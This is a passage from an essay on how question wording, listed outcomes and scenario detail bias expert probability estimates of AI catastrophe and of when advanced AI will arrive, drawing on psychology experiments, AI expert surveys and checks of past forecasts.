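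This remedy is risky when the question asks for the probability of the extreme future itself. A forecast range for next year's profits improves if both ends move outwards. But a story that makes extinction seem more likely than the reader's evidence supports raises the reader's estimate of extinction. AI surveys mostly ask for that probability directly, so the same effect that makes scenarios useful in a planning workshop could distort the surveys' results.

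In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports this kind of error among professionals. He had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. Afterwards they judged many of the possibilities more probable than before, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The exercise worsened the estimates of open-minded experts most, although they were otherwise the better forecasters. They could see how each story might come true, and they raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

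An AI expert could make the same mistake. Suppose she gives catastrophe a 5% chance, then reads four separate accounts of how it might happen and gives them 4%, 3%, 2% and 2%. If no two can happen together, her answers now imply at least an 11% chance of catastrophe. The increase isn't necessarily an error, since one of the accounts may describe a danger she had overlooked. Tetlock could be sure that something was wrong because his experts' totals exceeded 100%. The total for a short list of disasters stays far below that, so it can't show whether she has learned something new or been swayed by a good story. Asking her for the probability of a good outcome as well would at least show whether the two still add up to 100%. Rescaling them to 100% would hide the inconsistency without removing its cause, because the outcome with the most detailed stories would still get too large a share. People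 also tend to shift their estimates towards equal shares for each listed outcome, which can add to the distortion.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued about scenarios without probabilities for decades. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used a single baseline scenario for emissions. Girod (2006), in *Why six baseline scenarios?*, describes how two later series each had six baselines, all of which were supposed to show what would happen without climate policy.

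Such scenarios usually came without probabilities. According to Parson, their developers wouldn't say whether emissions were more likely to fall in the middle of the range than at its edges, or how likely they were to fall outside it. They called the scenarios "all plausible" or "equally sound". Parson reports the objection that this hides a judgement about probability, since nobody can call a scenario plausible without one. He thinks the business planners' excuse doesn't work here. Emissions are a quantity, so experts can give probabilities for ranges of values, and the thousands of officials and engineers who use the scenarios didn't help write them and can't guess what the developers had in mind.

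In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith criticized the detailed storylines behind such scenarios on psychological grounds. They argued that adding detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. A reader can therefore overestimate the probability of one path to high emissions and underestimate the probability of high emissions overall. A single detailed story of AI catastrophe could distort estimates in the same way.

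Parson thinks the best reason to state probabilities is that doing so lets scenario authors include the worst cases. Authors tended to leave out extremes because an extreme future presented without a probability looks about as likely as the three or four ordinary ones beside it. The sea-level scenarios in the IPCC's then-latest assessment excluded the loss of a major ice sheet, and no public scenario examined a breakdown in world development. The authors could have included either one and used a label such as "1% chance" to tell readers how seriously to take it.

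People who write AI scenarios face the same choice about whether to state a probability of extinction. Climate scenarios are only a partial guide, because experts can use physical models and long records to help judge emissions and sea levels but have nothing comparable for extinction by AI. Stating a probability of 1% would show what the author believes, but readers might mistake it for a measurement.

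### Planning for advanced AI without a single number

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) largely side with the scenario planners in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that the research organization RAND published in April 2026. They advise governments to use forecasts to choose and structure scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". They compare the arrival of artificial general intelligence to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on how probable they are, by asking whether an event is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether anyone is ready for it.

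Sarma and colleagues have a good answer to the middle-scenario problem. They warn against planning for comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and want agencies to include scenarios in which advanced AI arrives very soon. They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI taking over more than half of AI research. Officials who have chosen such events don't have to settle on one scenario today.

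They also object that a bare probability, such as a 20% chance of some event, doesn't tell an official whether a particular policy would reduce it to 10% or only to 19%. They would rather ask forecasters how the future changes under different policies. Parson noticed a similar difficulty with emissions. A city planning its sea defences wants to know what other countries will probably do, while a government deciding on its own cuts needs to compare futures with and without them. But a forecast of what happens under each policy is still a probability, so this is a reason to ask better questions rather than to leave out the numbers.

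Whether a planner can do without a number depends on what the preparation costs. A contingency plan is cheap enough to write whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. For an expensive measure, let $c$ be its cost, $r$ the share of the risk it removes and $L$ the loss from a catastrophe. On a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, the measure is worth taking if the probability $p$ satisfies

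$$p > \frac{c}{rL}.$$

Suppose a delay in AI development would cost 0.5% of a year's world output and remove a tenth of the risk, and a government counts a catastrophe as the loss of 20 years' output. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.25%. Officials who disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 10% can still agree on the delay, which supports RAND's advice not to argue over precise figures. If one official thinks the risk is 5% and another thinks it is 0.01%, they can't agree on the delay, and calling the scenario "plausible" doesn't help them. They need at least a rough probability, and a question format that doesn't shift their estimates across the threshold.

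Scenarios also have less impact when they identify a threat with no viable response, according to a European Environment Agency review of the limited research on what scenarios achieve. An official shown extinction as the worst case, with no probability and no measure that would reduce the risk, might understandably go back to the middle scenario.

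## Why listing outcomes changes their probabilities

A common way to get a rough probability of catastrophe from experts is to give them a list of outcomes and have them divide 100% among the entries. The list affects their answers because people start near equal shares and adjust too little. A rare outcome with its own entry therefore tends to get more probability than the expert's beliefs justify. A "most likely" question has the opposite effect because it leaves rare outcomes out.

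### The pull towards equal shares

Even the wording of a question can suggest a list of outcomes. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some University of Chicago undergraduates how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the following week, and asked others how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. The two questions describe the same event, but the median answer was 30% for the first and 15% for the second, according to a chapter by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb in *Experimental Business Research* (Zwick and Rapoport, 2005).

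Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week brings two possibilities to mind, yes and no, and an equal split gives each 50%. Asking which day will be hottest brings seven possibilities to mind, and an equal split gives each about 14%. Psychologists call this equal share, $1/n$ for $n$ possibilities, the ignorance prior, because it is a natural answer for someone who knows nothing that distinguishes the possibilities. Partition dependence means that people's probability estimates tend to shift with how the possible outcomes are divided up.

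### Trained assessors

Training in probability doesn't remove the effect. In one of five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) tested members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise decision analysis for a living. The members forecast the society's size in five years by dividing 100% among five ranges. Half of them saw one range above 1,000 members, and the other half saw four. The median probability of a membership above 1,000 was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

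Fox and Clemen also tested MBA students who had studied probability and decision trees. The students forecast the year-end levels of two stock indices: the NASDAQ, which they knew fairly well, and the Jakarta index, which most knew nothing about. Three of the four ranges covered values up to 4,000 for one index, but only one did for the other. The last digit of each student's telephone number determined which index got which set of ranges, so the students could hardly take the ranges as a hint about the likely values.

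For Jakarta, the median answers exactly matched an equal split across the ranges. Students gave values up to 4,000 a 25% chance when one range covered them and 75% when three did. For the NASDAQ, the figures were 25% and 50%.

A simple formula can turn these gaps into an estimate of how strong the pull is. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of the person's own assessment and equal shares. If $p$ is the belief, $w$ the weight on equal shares, and $k$ of the $n$ listed outcomes make up the event, then

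$$\text{reported probability} = (1-w)\,p + w\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

For the decision analysts, increasing the number of ranges above 1,000 from one to four raised the equal share by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%. The median answer rose by 15 points, so $w$ is 15/60, or 25%, and the implied underlying belief is about 9%. The same calculation gives a $w$ of 50% for the NASDAQ and 100% for Jakarta. These figures are rough because each compares medians from different groups of people.

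### A 2% belief on lists of different lengths

Suppose an expert believes that AI catastrophe has a 2% chance, and the pull moves the answer one fifth of the way to the equal share, which is weaker than any of the three pulls just calculated. Catastrophe appears once on each list.

| Outcomes listed | Equal share | Reported chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 8.3% |
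| 5 | 20% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.6% |

A yes-or-no question lists only two outcomes, so it inflates a small probability the most. If a researcher replaced it with three scenarios, this expert's reported chance would fall from 11.6% to 8.3%. Listing a worst case beside two other scenarios would still exaggerate the expert's belief, but less than a direct question would. Surveys have given AI experts lists of three scenarios and of five outcomes, and on this formula both would inflate a small probability less than a yes-or-no question.

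The probability given to catastrophe depends on the mix of outcomes listed as well as their number. If a list of four has three kinds of catastrophe and one good future, the total reported for catastrophe is 16.6%. With one kind of catastrophe and three good futures, it is 6.6%. A survey designer could therefore more than double the result by changing which outcomes are listed, without making any false statement.

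Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely can report too low a probability. Ben, who gives extinction a 40% chance, would report 38.7% on a list of three outcomes and 34% on a list of ten. Ana, who gives it 1%, would report 7.5% on the list of three. Ben's reported estimate on that list is only about five times Ana's, although his true estimate is forty times hers.

The formula applies only when people divide probability among the cases, not when they just describe a worst, a best and a most likely case. Describing the three cases could still affect their answer to a later yes-or-no question about catastrophe. The hottest-day experiment suggests that people respond to the possibilities they have in mind, so someone who has just written about three futures may start from a probability of one third instead of one half. This would lower a small estimate of catastrophe, but no known experiment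 has tested the effect with questions about AI.

### Describing a catastrophe by its routes

Adding detail to a description can raise its probability even if the list stays the same length. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

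$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Unpacking a general description, which means replacing it with a list of specific possibilities, usually increases its total support. Suppose "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 5 and "it doesn't" has 95, which gives a probability of 5%. An interviewer describes the catastrophe as coming from an engineered pandemic, a war, a loss of control over AI systems or some other cause. If these have supports of 3, 2, 3 and 1, the total is 9 and the probability rises to 8.7%. Unpacking the alternative instead lowers the probability of catastrophe. If a detailed account of how things could go well raises the support for "it doesn't" from 95 to 130, the probability falls from 5% to 3.7%.

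Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested for this effect by describing a patient with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Some gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw a longer list that added three diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The short-list group gave gastroenteritis 31%, and the long-list group gave it 16%.

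Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that the longer list reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked, or made those diseases more prominent. But the longer list also had six lines instead of three. If doctors divided the probability equally among the lines, everything except the two original diagnoses would get two thirds instead of one third. Partition dependence, the tendency to lean towards an equal split, would therefore shift the answers in the same direction.

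In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes that together covered every possibility: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Some medical students in Toronto estimated the probability that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and others estimated the probability that he would die during it. Their average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

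Support theory predicts both results, but a tendency to shift estimates towards 50% would also produce them. Estimates shifted this way on four separate yes-or-no questions can add up to far more than 100%, while estimates for two opposite outcomes still add up to 100%. If a survey's respondents estimate the chance of catastrophe and the chance of no catastrophe, checking the total therefore can't reveal this tendency.

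In support theory, the words used for an outcome can change its judged probability, while partition dependence comes from the number of separate outcomes a person considers. Fox and Clemen separated the two explanations by asking about the next top-ranked business school in *Business Week*. According to the chapter in Zwick and Rapoport, the judged probability of "a school other than Wharton" rose when Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford each had their own line, but not when the question named them within a single description.

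In that test, separate lines had more effect than extra words. But people ranking business schools already have Harvard in mind, so naming it doesn't remind them of anything. A respondent may not have thought of every way AI could cause a catastrophe, so naming those ways could have more effect. The effect could also go the other way, since naming atypical examples lowered the total in some experiments.

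Unpacking can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students the case of a woman with fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. When the researchers named only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when the researchers also named four more serious conditions.

### A large replication

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's five studies with 603 American adults. Reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Each cell in the table gives two figures, the first for the wording that suggests two possibilities and the second for the wording that suggests several. All figures are medians except those in the last row.

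| Question | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 30% / 15% | 24% / 15% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 69% / 71% | 60% / 71% |
| An applicant gets a job offer | 40% / 23% | 70% / 50% |
| A named team wins the lacrosse scoring title | not reported | 20% / 15% |
| A named stock rises most on the Dow | not reported | 10% / 5% |
| Share of people who bet on that stock | 23% / 11% | 21% / 24% |

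Thinking of individual outcomes can also raise estimates, as it did in the weekday question. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so thinking of individual days raises the equal share from 50% to 71%, and the answers rose too. In the job question, having some relevant knowledge didn't remove the effect. Participants read part of a recommendation letter and knew that the company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants, but the wording still moved their answers by 20 points.

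Neither stock result replicated. The difference between 10% and 5% wasn't statistically significant, and the wording had no significant effect on the bet, in which people chose between a certain $10 and a chance of $50. Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgements may work differently. Or people may have thought of all 30 companies in the index whichever wording they read, since about 41% in each group gave the stock a chance of 8% or less. The bet was also hypothetical in the replication, whereas Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to their choices.

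Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful. Espinosa (2025), who recommended the paper after peer review, agrees in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*. The replication atlas on FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* page records it as "mixed". Of the eleven effects that Ding and Feldman compared with the originals, one was about as large, seven were smaller and three were absent. For AI estimates, the reduced size of the effects matters more than how the replication is labelled. Under the mixing formula, the medians for the hottest day imply a pull of about 42% in the original study and 25% in the replication.

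### Working back to the belief

If the pull were predictable, an analyst could remove it. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, develops a model for this purpose. A person wants to report something close to their real belief but also wants to remain noncommittal, which in the model means keeping the probabilities close to equal. If $\pi$ is the belief, $u$ the equal shares and $D$ a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the person reports the $\mu$ that minimizes

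$$\lambda\, D(\mu \,\|\, \pi) + (1-\lambda)\, D(\mu \,\|\, u).$$

The solution raises each believed probability to the power $\lambda$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\lambda}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{\lambda}}.$$

The person reports the belief exactly at $\lambda = 1$ and gives every outcome an equal share at $\lambda = 0$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the person exaggerates the differences between outcomes.

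This model takes a geometric average of the belief and the equal share, whereas the mixing formula takes an ordinary average. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a 2% belief becomes 6.2% on a yes-or-no question and, if the other outcomes are equally likely, 5.1% on a list of three and 3.3% on a list of ten, so a longer list still inflates the belief less. The two models differ greatly for small probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, this model raises a belief of 0.01% to only 0.16%, while the mixing formula with a pull of one fifth raises it to 10%.

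Suleymanov tested the model on an earlier experiment in which 308 Berkeley students estimated the chances of various numbers of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Because the true probabilities are known, fitting the model shows how strongly each list shifted the students' estimates.

| Outcomes listed | Best-fitting $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| 11 (each number of heads separately) | 0.82 |
| 5 (0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10) | 2.17 |
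| 3 (0–4, 5, 6–10) | 0.05 |
| 2 (one number of heads, or any other) | 0.70 |

With three outcomes, the students gave each a probability close to a third, although exactly five heads has a probability of only 25%. With five outcomes, they exaggerated the differences between the probabilities. Suleymanov thinks they were confident that five heads was the most likely single result, and that such confidence varies with the list. An analyst therefore can't measure the distortion on one list and use it to correct another.

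Suleymanov's method recovers beliefs from separate yes-or-no questions about each outcome. Suppose someone believes three possible futures have probabilities of 2%, 38% and 60%. With $\lambda = 0.7$, they answer 6.2%, 41.5% and 57.0%, which add up to 104.7%. The analyst finds the $\lambda$ that makes the corrected answers add up to 100%, which recovers the original beliefs.

The method works on the students' averages, but it would be unreliable for one expert's estimate of a small risk. If the expert rounds their answers to 5%, 40% and 55%, the total is 100%, so the analyst finds no distortion. The analyst then accepts the 5%, which is two and a half times what the expert really believes.

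### How knowledge weakens the pull

The MBA students relied on equal shares much less for the NASDAQ than for Jakarta, and knowledge also reduced this reliance in other experiments. The chapter in Zwick and Rapoport describes an experiment in which people watched coloured shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each kind had appeared. Their estimates drifted towards a quarter for each of the four shapes and a half for each of the two colours. Seeing the objects more often and for longer reduced the drift but didn't always eliminate it.

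*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a mathematical model of judgement, offers a reason for this. In this model, people combine a few remembered or imagined cases with a prior assumption that all the outcomes are equally likely, rather than adjusting too little from a starting point. Suppose the assumption counts as one case of disaster and one of safety. After ten real cases without a disaster, the estimate is 1/12, or 8.3%. After a hundred, it is 1/102, or about 1%. On this account, the pull towards equal probabilities is a sensible response to having little evidence, but it still leads to contradictions when the same person answers differently for different lists.

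Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't eliminate partition dependence. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) found it in people's lower and upper probabilities, though some people widened their range to cover both ways of dividing the outcomes. In expert surveys, earlier answers can also distort later ones by acting as anchors. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* describes a model that estimates both biases together and corrects for them.

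AI researchers know far more about AI than the students knew about the Jakarta index, but they have no past AI catastrophes to draw on. Their median answer to Grace and colleagues' direct question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%, which puts some limit on the pull. Under the mixing formula, a pull stronger than a tenth would push a yes-or-no answer above 5% even for someone who believes the risk is zero, so the one-fifth pull in the illustration is too strong for these researchers. Suleymanov's formula allows more distortion, since with $\lambda = 0.7$ an answer of 5% would come from a belief of about 1.5%. Testing which formula is closer would require a survey that randomly gave AI researchers lists of different lengths, and no known survey has done that for catastrophe.

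## Three-point questions about when advanced AI will arrive

No survey has randomized the format of a question about AI catastrophe in this way, but AI Impacts has done so for questions about when advanced AI will arrive. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) randomly assigns each researcher one version of such a question. The survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions, so results from one wave can be checked against those from another.

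The early dates in these answers matter most for estimating the risk of catastrophe. If AI that outperforms people at everything arrives in five years, its developers will have much less time to learn to control it than if it arrives in fifty.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate the number of years until a milestone becomes that likely. The other half receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability of reaching the milestone by then. Neither version uses the words "worst", "best" or "most likely".

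The broadest milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to estimate when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted them.

Adamczewski lists the median answers to this question in 2023. With set probabilities, they were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. With set years, they were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Suppose Carol gave exactly the first set of answers and Dan exactly the second. The analyst fits each of them a gamma curve, with density

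$$f(t) \propto t^{\,k-1} e^{-t/\theta},$$

where $t$ is the number of years from the survey, $k$ sets the shape and $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis. The fit with the smallest squared error has $k \approx 1.6$ and $\theta \approx 15.5$ for Carol, and $k \approx 1.3$ and $\theta \approx 39$ for Dan.

| Chance of arrival within | Carol's answer | Carol's curve | Dan's answer | Dan's curve |
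|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | | 0.9% | | 1% |
| 5 years | 10% | 9.5% | | 5.5% |
| 10 years | | 24% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 20 years | 50% | 50% | 30% | 27% |
| 40 years | | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| 50 years | 90% | 89.5% | | 61% |

Carol gave no probability for any date before year five. Her answers would fit someone who puts the whole 10% on next year, perhaps because of a rumoured breakthrough, or someone who thinks nothing can happen before year four. The gamma curve spreads the 10% smoothly and gives the first year 0.9%. A Weibull curve, another standard shape, fits her three answers slightly better and gives a modestly higher 1.2%. The probability in the gamma curve's tail also shrinks much more slowly than it did in the PERT extinction example. Halving the time near the start of Carol's curve divides the probability by about three, whereas halving the distance to the minimum in the PERT example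 divided it by 14.

Dan's answers are harder to fit. A gamma curve can't pass through all three of his points, and the compromise raises his chance of arrival within ten years from 10% to 12.5%. It also gives an 87% chance of arrival within a century, which Dan never said. He may think that machines will either reach this level within about 40 years or never reach it. A gamma curve can't represent "never", because it always assigns a total probability of 100% to arrival at some point.

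Some respondents seem to have wanted to answer "never", which the form didn't allow. The median number of years for a 90% chance was 50, but the mean was about 457,000, so at least a few people entered enormous numbers, which they may have meant as "never".

### Set years give later dates

Carol and Dan represent two randomly chosen halves of the same population, so their beliefs should match. But Dan's dates for a 10% chance and a 50% chance are both twice as far away as Carol's. Grace and colleagues' pooled results from 2023 show the same gap, with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years among respondents given set probabilities and within 34 years among those given set years. Set years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

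The effect is just as visible in Adamczewski's analysis of when AI could fully automate a single job, retail salesperson. Among respondents given set years, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those given set probabilities, about 85% gave a date earlier than 2043 for a 50% chance.

The pull towards equal shares doesn't explain this. Whether a milestone will arrive within ten years is a yes-or-no question, so the pull should raise small probabilities and make early arrival look more likely. But Dan's half of the sample gave lower probabilities for the near future than Carol's answers imply. Either the pull is weak for these researchers or something stronger counteracts it. Respondents may take the 10, 20 and 40 years listed on the form as normal waiting times. The difference may also arise because set probabilities make a sceptic name a date for a 50% chance, even if the sceptic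 doubts that the event will ever be that likely.

Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. They show each respondent only one version to avoid confusion. This keeps one version from influencing answers to the other, but it leaves unknown whether a researcher shown both would notice the contradiction and, if so, which answer they would keep.

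How much a doubled date changes the chance of catastrophe depends on how dangerous late arrival is. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if advanced AI arrives within ten years and 5% if it arrives later. The overall chance is then 8.6% with Carol's curve and 6.9% with Dan's. The format halves the chance of early arrival but lowers the chance of catastrophe by only a fifth, because late arrival is also dangerous in this example. If the danger came entirely from early arrival, the format would halve the chance of catastrophe too.

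### The same two formats on another question

The gap doesn't appear in every survey. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. They too asked some people for the probability by set dates and others for the date matching set probabilities.

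| AI researchers' median answers | |
|---|---|
| Set dates | 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 |
| Set probabilities | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in the median forecast between the two formats. So asking about set years doesn't always produce the doubling seen in ESPAI. The effect may depend on the particular years or the subject.

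The researchers' raw answers still disagree at the late end, where 2100 gets 70% when the question sets the dates and 90% when it sets the probabilities. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people given set probabilities couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. When the survey asked for the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, the researchers' mean answer was 29%. Someone who gives "never" a 29% chance can't truthfully name a date by which arrival is 90% likely, because their probability never gets above 71%, but they can answer truthfully when the question sets the dates.

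The two formats give similar results at the early end. A straight line between the researchers' answers for 2024 and 2034 reaches 10% in about 2028, two years before the date the other half gave. This is the opposite of ESPAI's pattern, in which set dates give the later year.

### Tasks and occupations

A seemingly trivial change in the question produces an even larger gap. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The table gives the pooled year for a 50% chance of each.

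| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The predicted date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in each survey it was more than sixty years later.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they list several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may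 have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions said not to.

The warm-up questions seem the most interesting possible cause, because they resemble unpacking. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and about the hardest job to automate, has fresh reasons to expect a delay. If that is the cause, the dates for occupations might be better considered rather than more biased. Researchers could test this by giving the warm-up questions to half of the people asked about tasks.

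Another result in the 2023 survey fits the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they joined it. At the same average speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far below the 93 years for occupations. But the estimate is for individual areas, and the last one to reach human level would take longer than the median one.

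The 69-year gap between the 2023 medians matters less for catastrophe than its size suggests, because answers to the two wordings differ most about the distant future, where a planner has the least to decide. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Ten years is still a long time to someone preparing for early arrival, who in October 2023 would have had four years' notice under the first date and fourteen under the second.

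All these dates reflect what respondents believed when they were surveyed. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, whereas it had moved by one year in the previous six. The researchers who answered in 2023 hadn't seen any of the AI systems released in the following three years.

### What the analyst adds

Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results to see how much they depend on the analyst's choices. He combined the answers about tasks and occupations, treating them as answers to two versions of one question. He also replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three answers, and took the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean.

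| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated median for occupations is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The date by which advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving is the most useful one for judging early arrival. That date is 2031 in the published result for tasks and 2048 in Adamczewski's combined result, although no respondent changed an answer.

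Adamczewski is highly confident in the flexible curves, but they hardly change the pooled result. He is moderately confident in combining the two wordings. Taking the median has one of the largest effects, but he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose it largely for convenience, because the median comes out the same whether the analyst pools probabilities for each year or years for each probability.

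Most respondents give the near future a low probability, and a minority give it a high one. The high answers raise the mean but not the median, so the median puts the early dates later. If each expert is equally likely to have the right picture of AI, the mean is the figure to plan with, for the same reason as it was for the expert whose belief had two peaks. An analyst who distrusts the highest answers has a reason to prefer the median, but most of the early tail then disappears because of that distrust, not because of the survey results.

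The mean largely ignores differences between very small probabilities. Adamczewski measured this effect by comparing the mean with the geometric mean of the odds. The two roughly agreed only after he raised every probability below 10% to about 10% and lowered every one above 90% to about 90%. He considers that extreme, given that half of the respondents had to answer at exactly 10% and 90%.

Pooling also hides how much the experts disagree. On the combined question, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Some of that spread arises because the pool combines answers to different versions of the question. Adamczewski mentions that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. He pools the versions anyway to give readers something they can use, but recommends always giving at least two dates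 with their probabilities.

Forecasts on other AI questions vary in a similar way. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated forecasting survey, since 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's stated uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. A range that reflects only one typical expert's uncertainty therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

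### Forecasts that came due

Disputes about wording matter more because nobody can yet check which version gave the right dates for high-level machine intelligence, which hasn't arrived. But the predicted dates for some smaller milestones have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

AI Impacts sent its December 2024 wave to the same kind of researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median forecast among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The median forecast in the 2023 wave was 27 years, or about 2050. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

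That is a large miss, but it is weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems. In 2026, a forecast of 2054 can be proved wrong only if the event comes early. Forecasts that are too optimistic can't be proved wrong until their dates pass. Probabilities for a far-off year are also hard to judge from one early event. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues add that a quarter of the experts were at about 81% and a quarter at about 30%. An event in 2026 makes the higher figure look better, but it doesn't show that 60% was a mistake.

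Forecasts of a quantity on a set date are fairer, because they can miss in either direction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected many of these. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting world events, and 89 experts. They gave percentiles for quantities and dates, and probabilities for yes-or-no events. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-run questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

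LEAP's panellists began three years later and made the same kind of error. The table combines results from Todd, who is a panellist, with one result from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
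| Score on hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

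Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, someone who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done well.

There were exceptions. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, and he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for most of that year's benchmarks were close, though the one for a test of hacking skill was about 20 percentage points too low.

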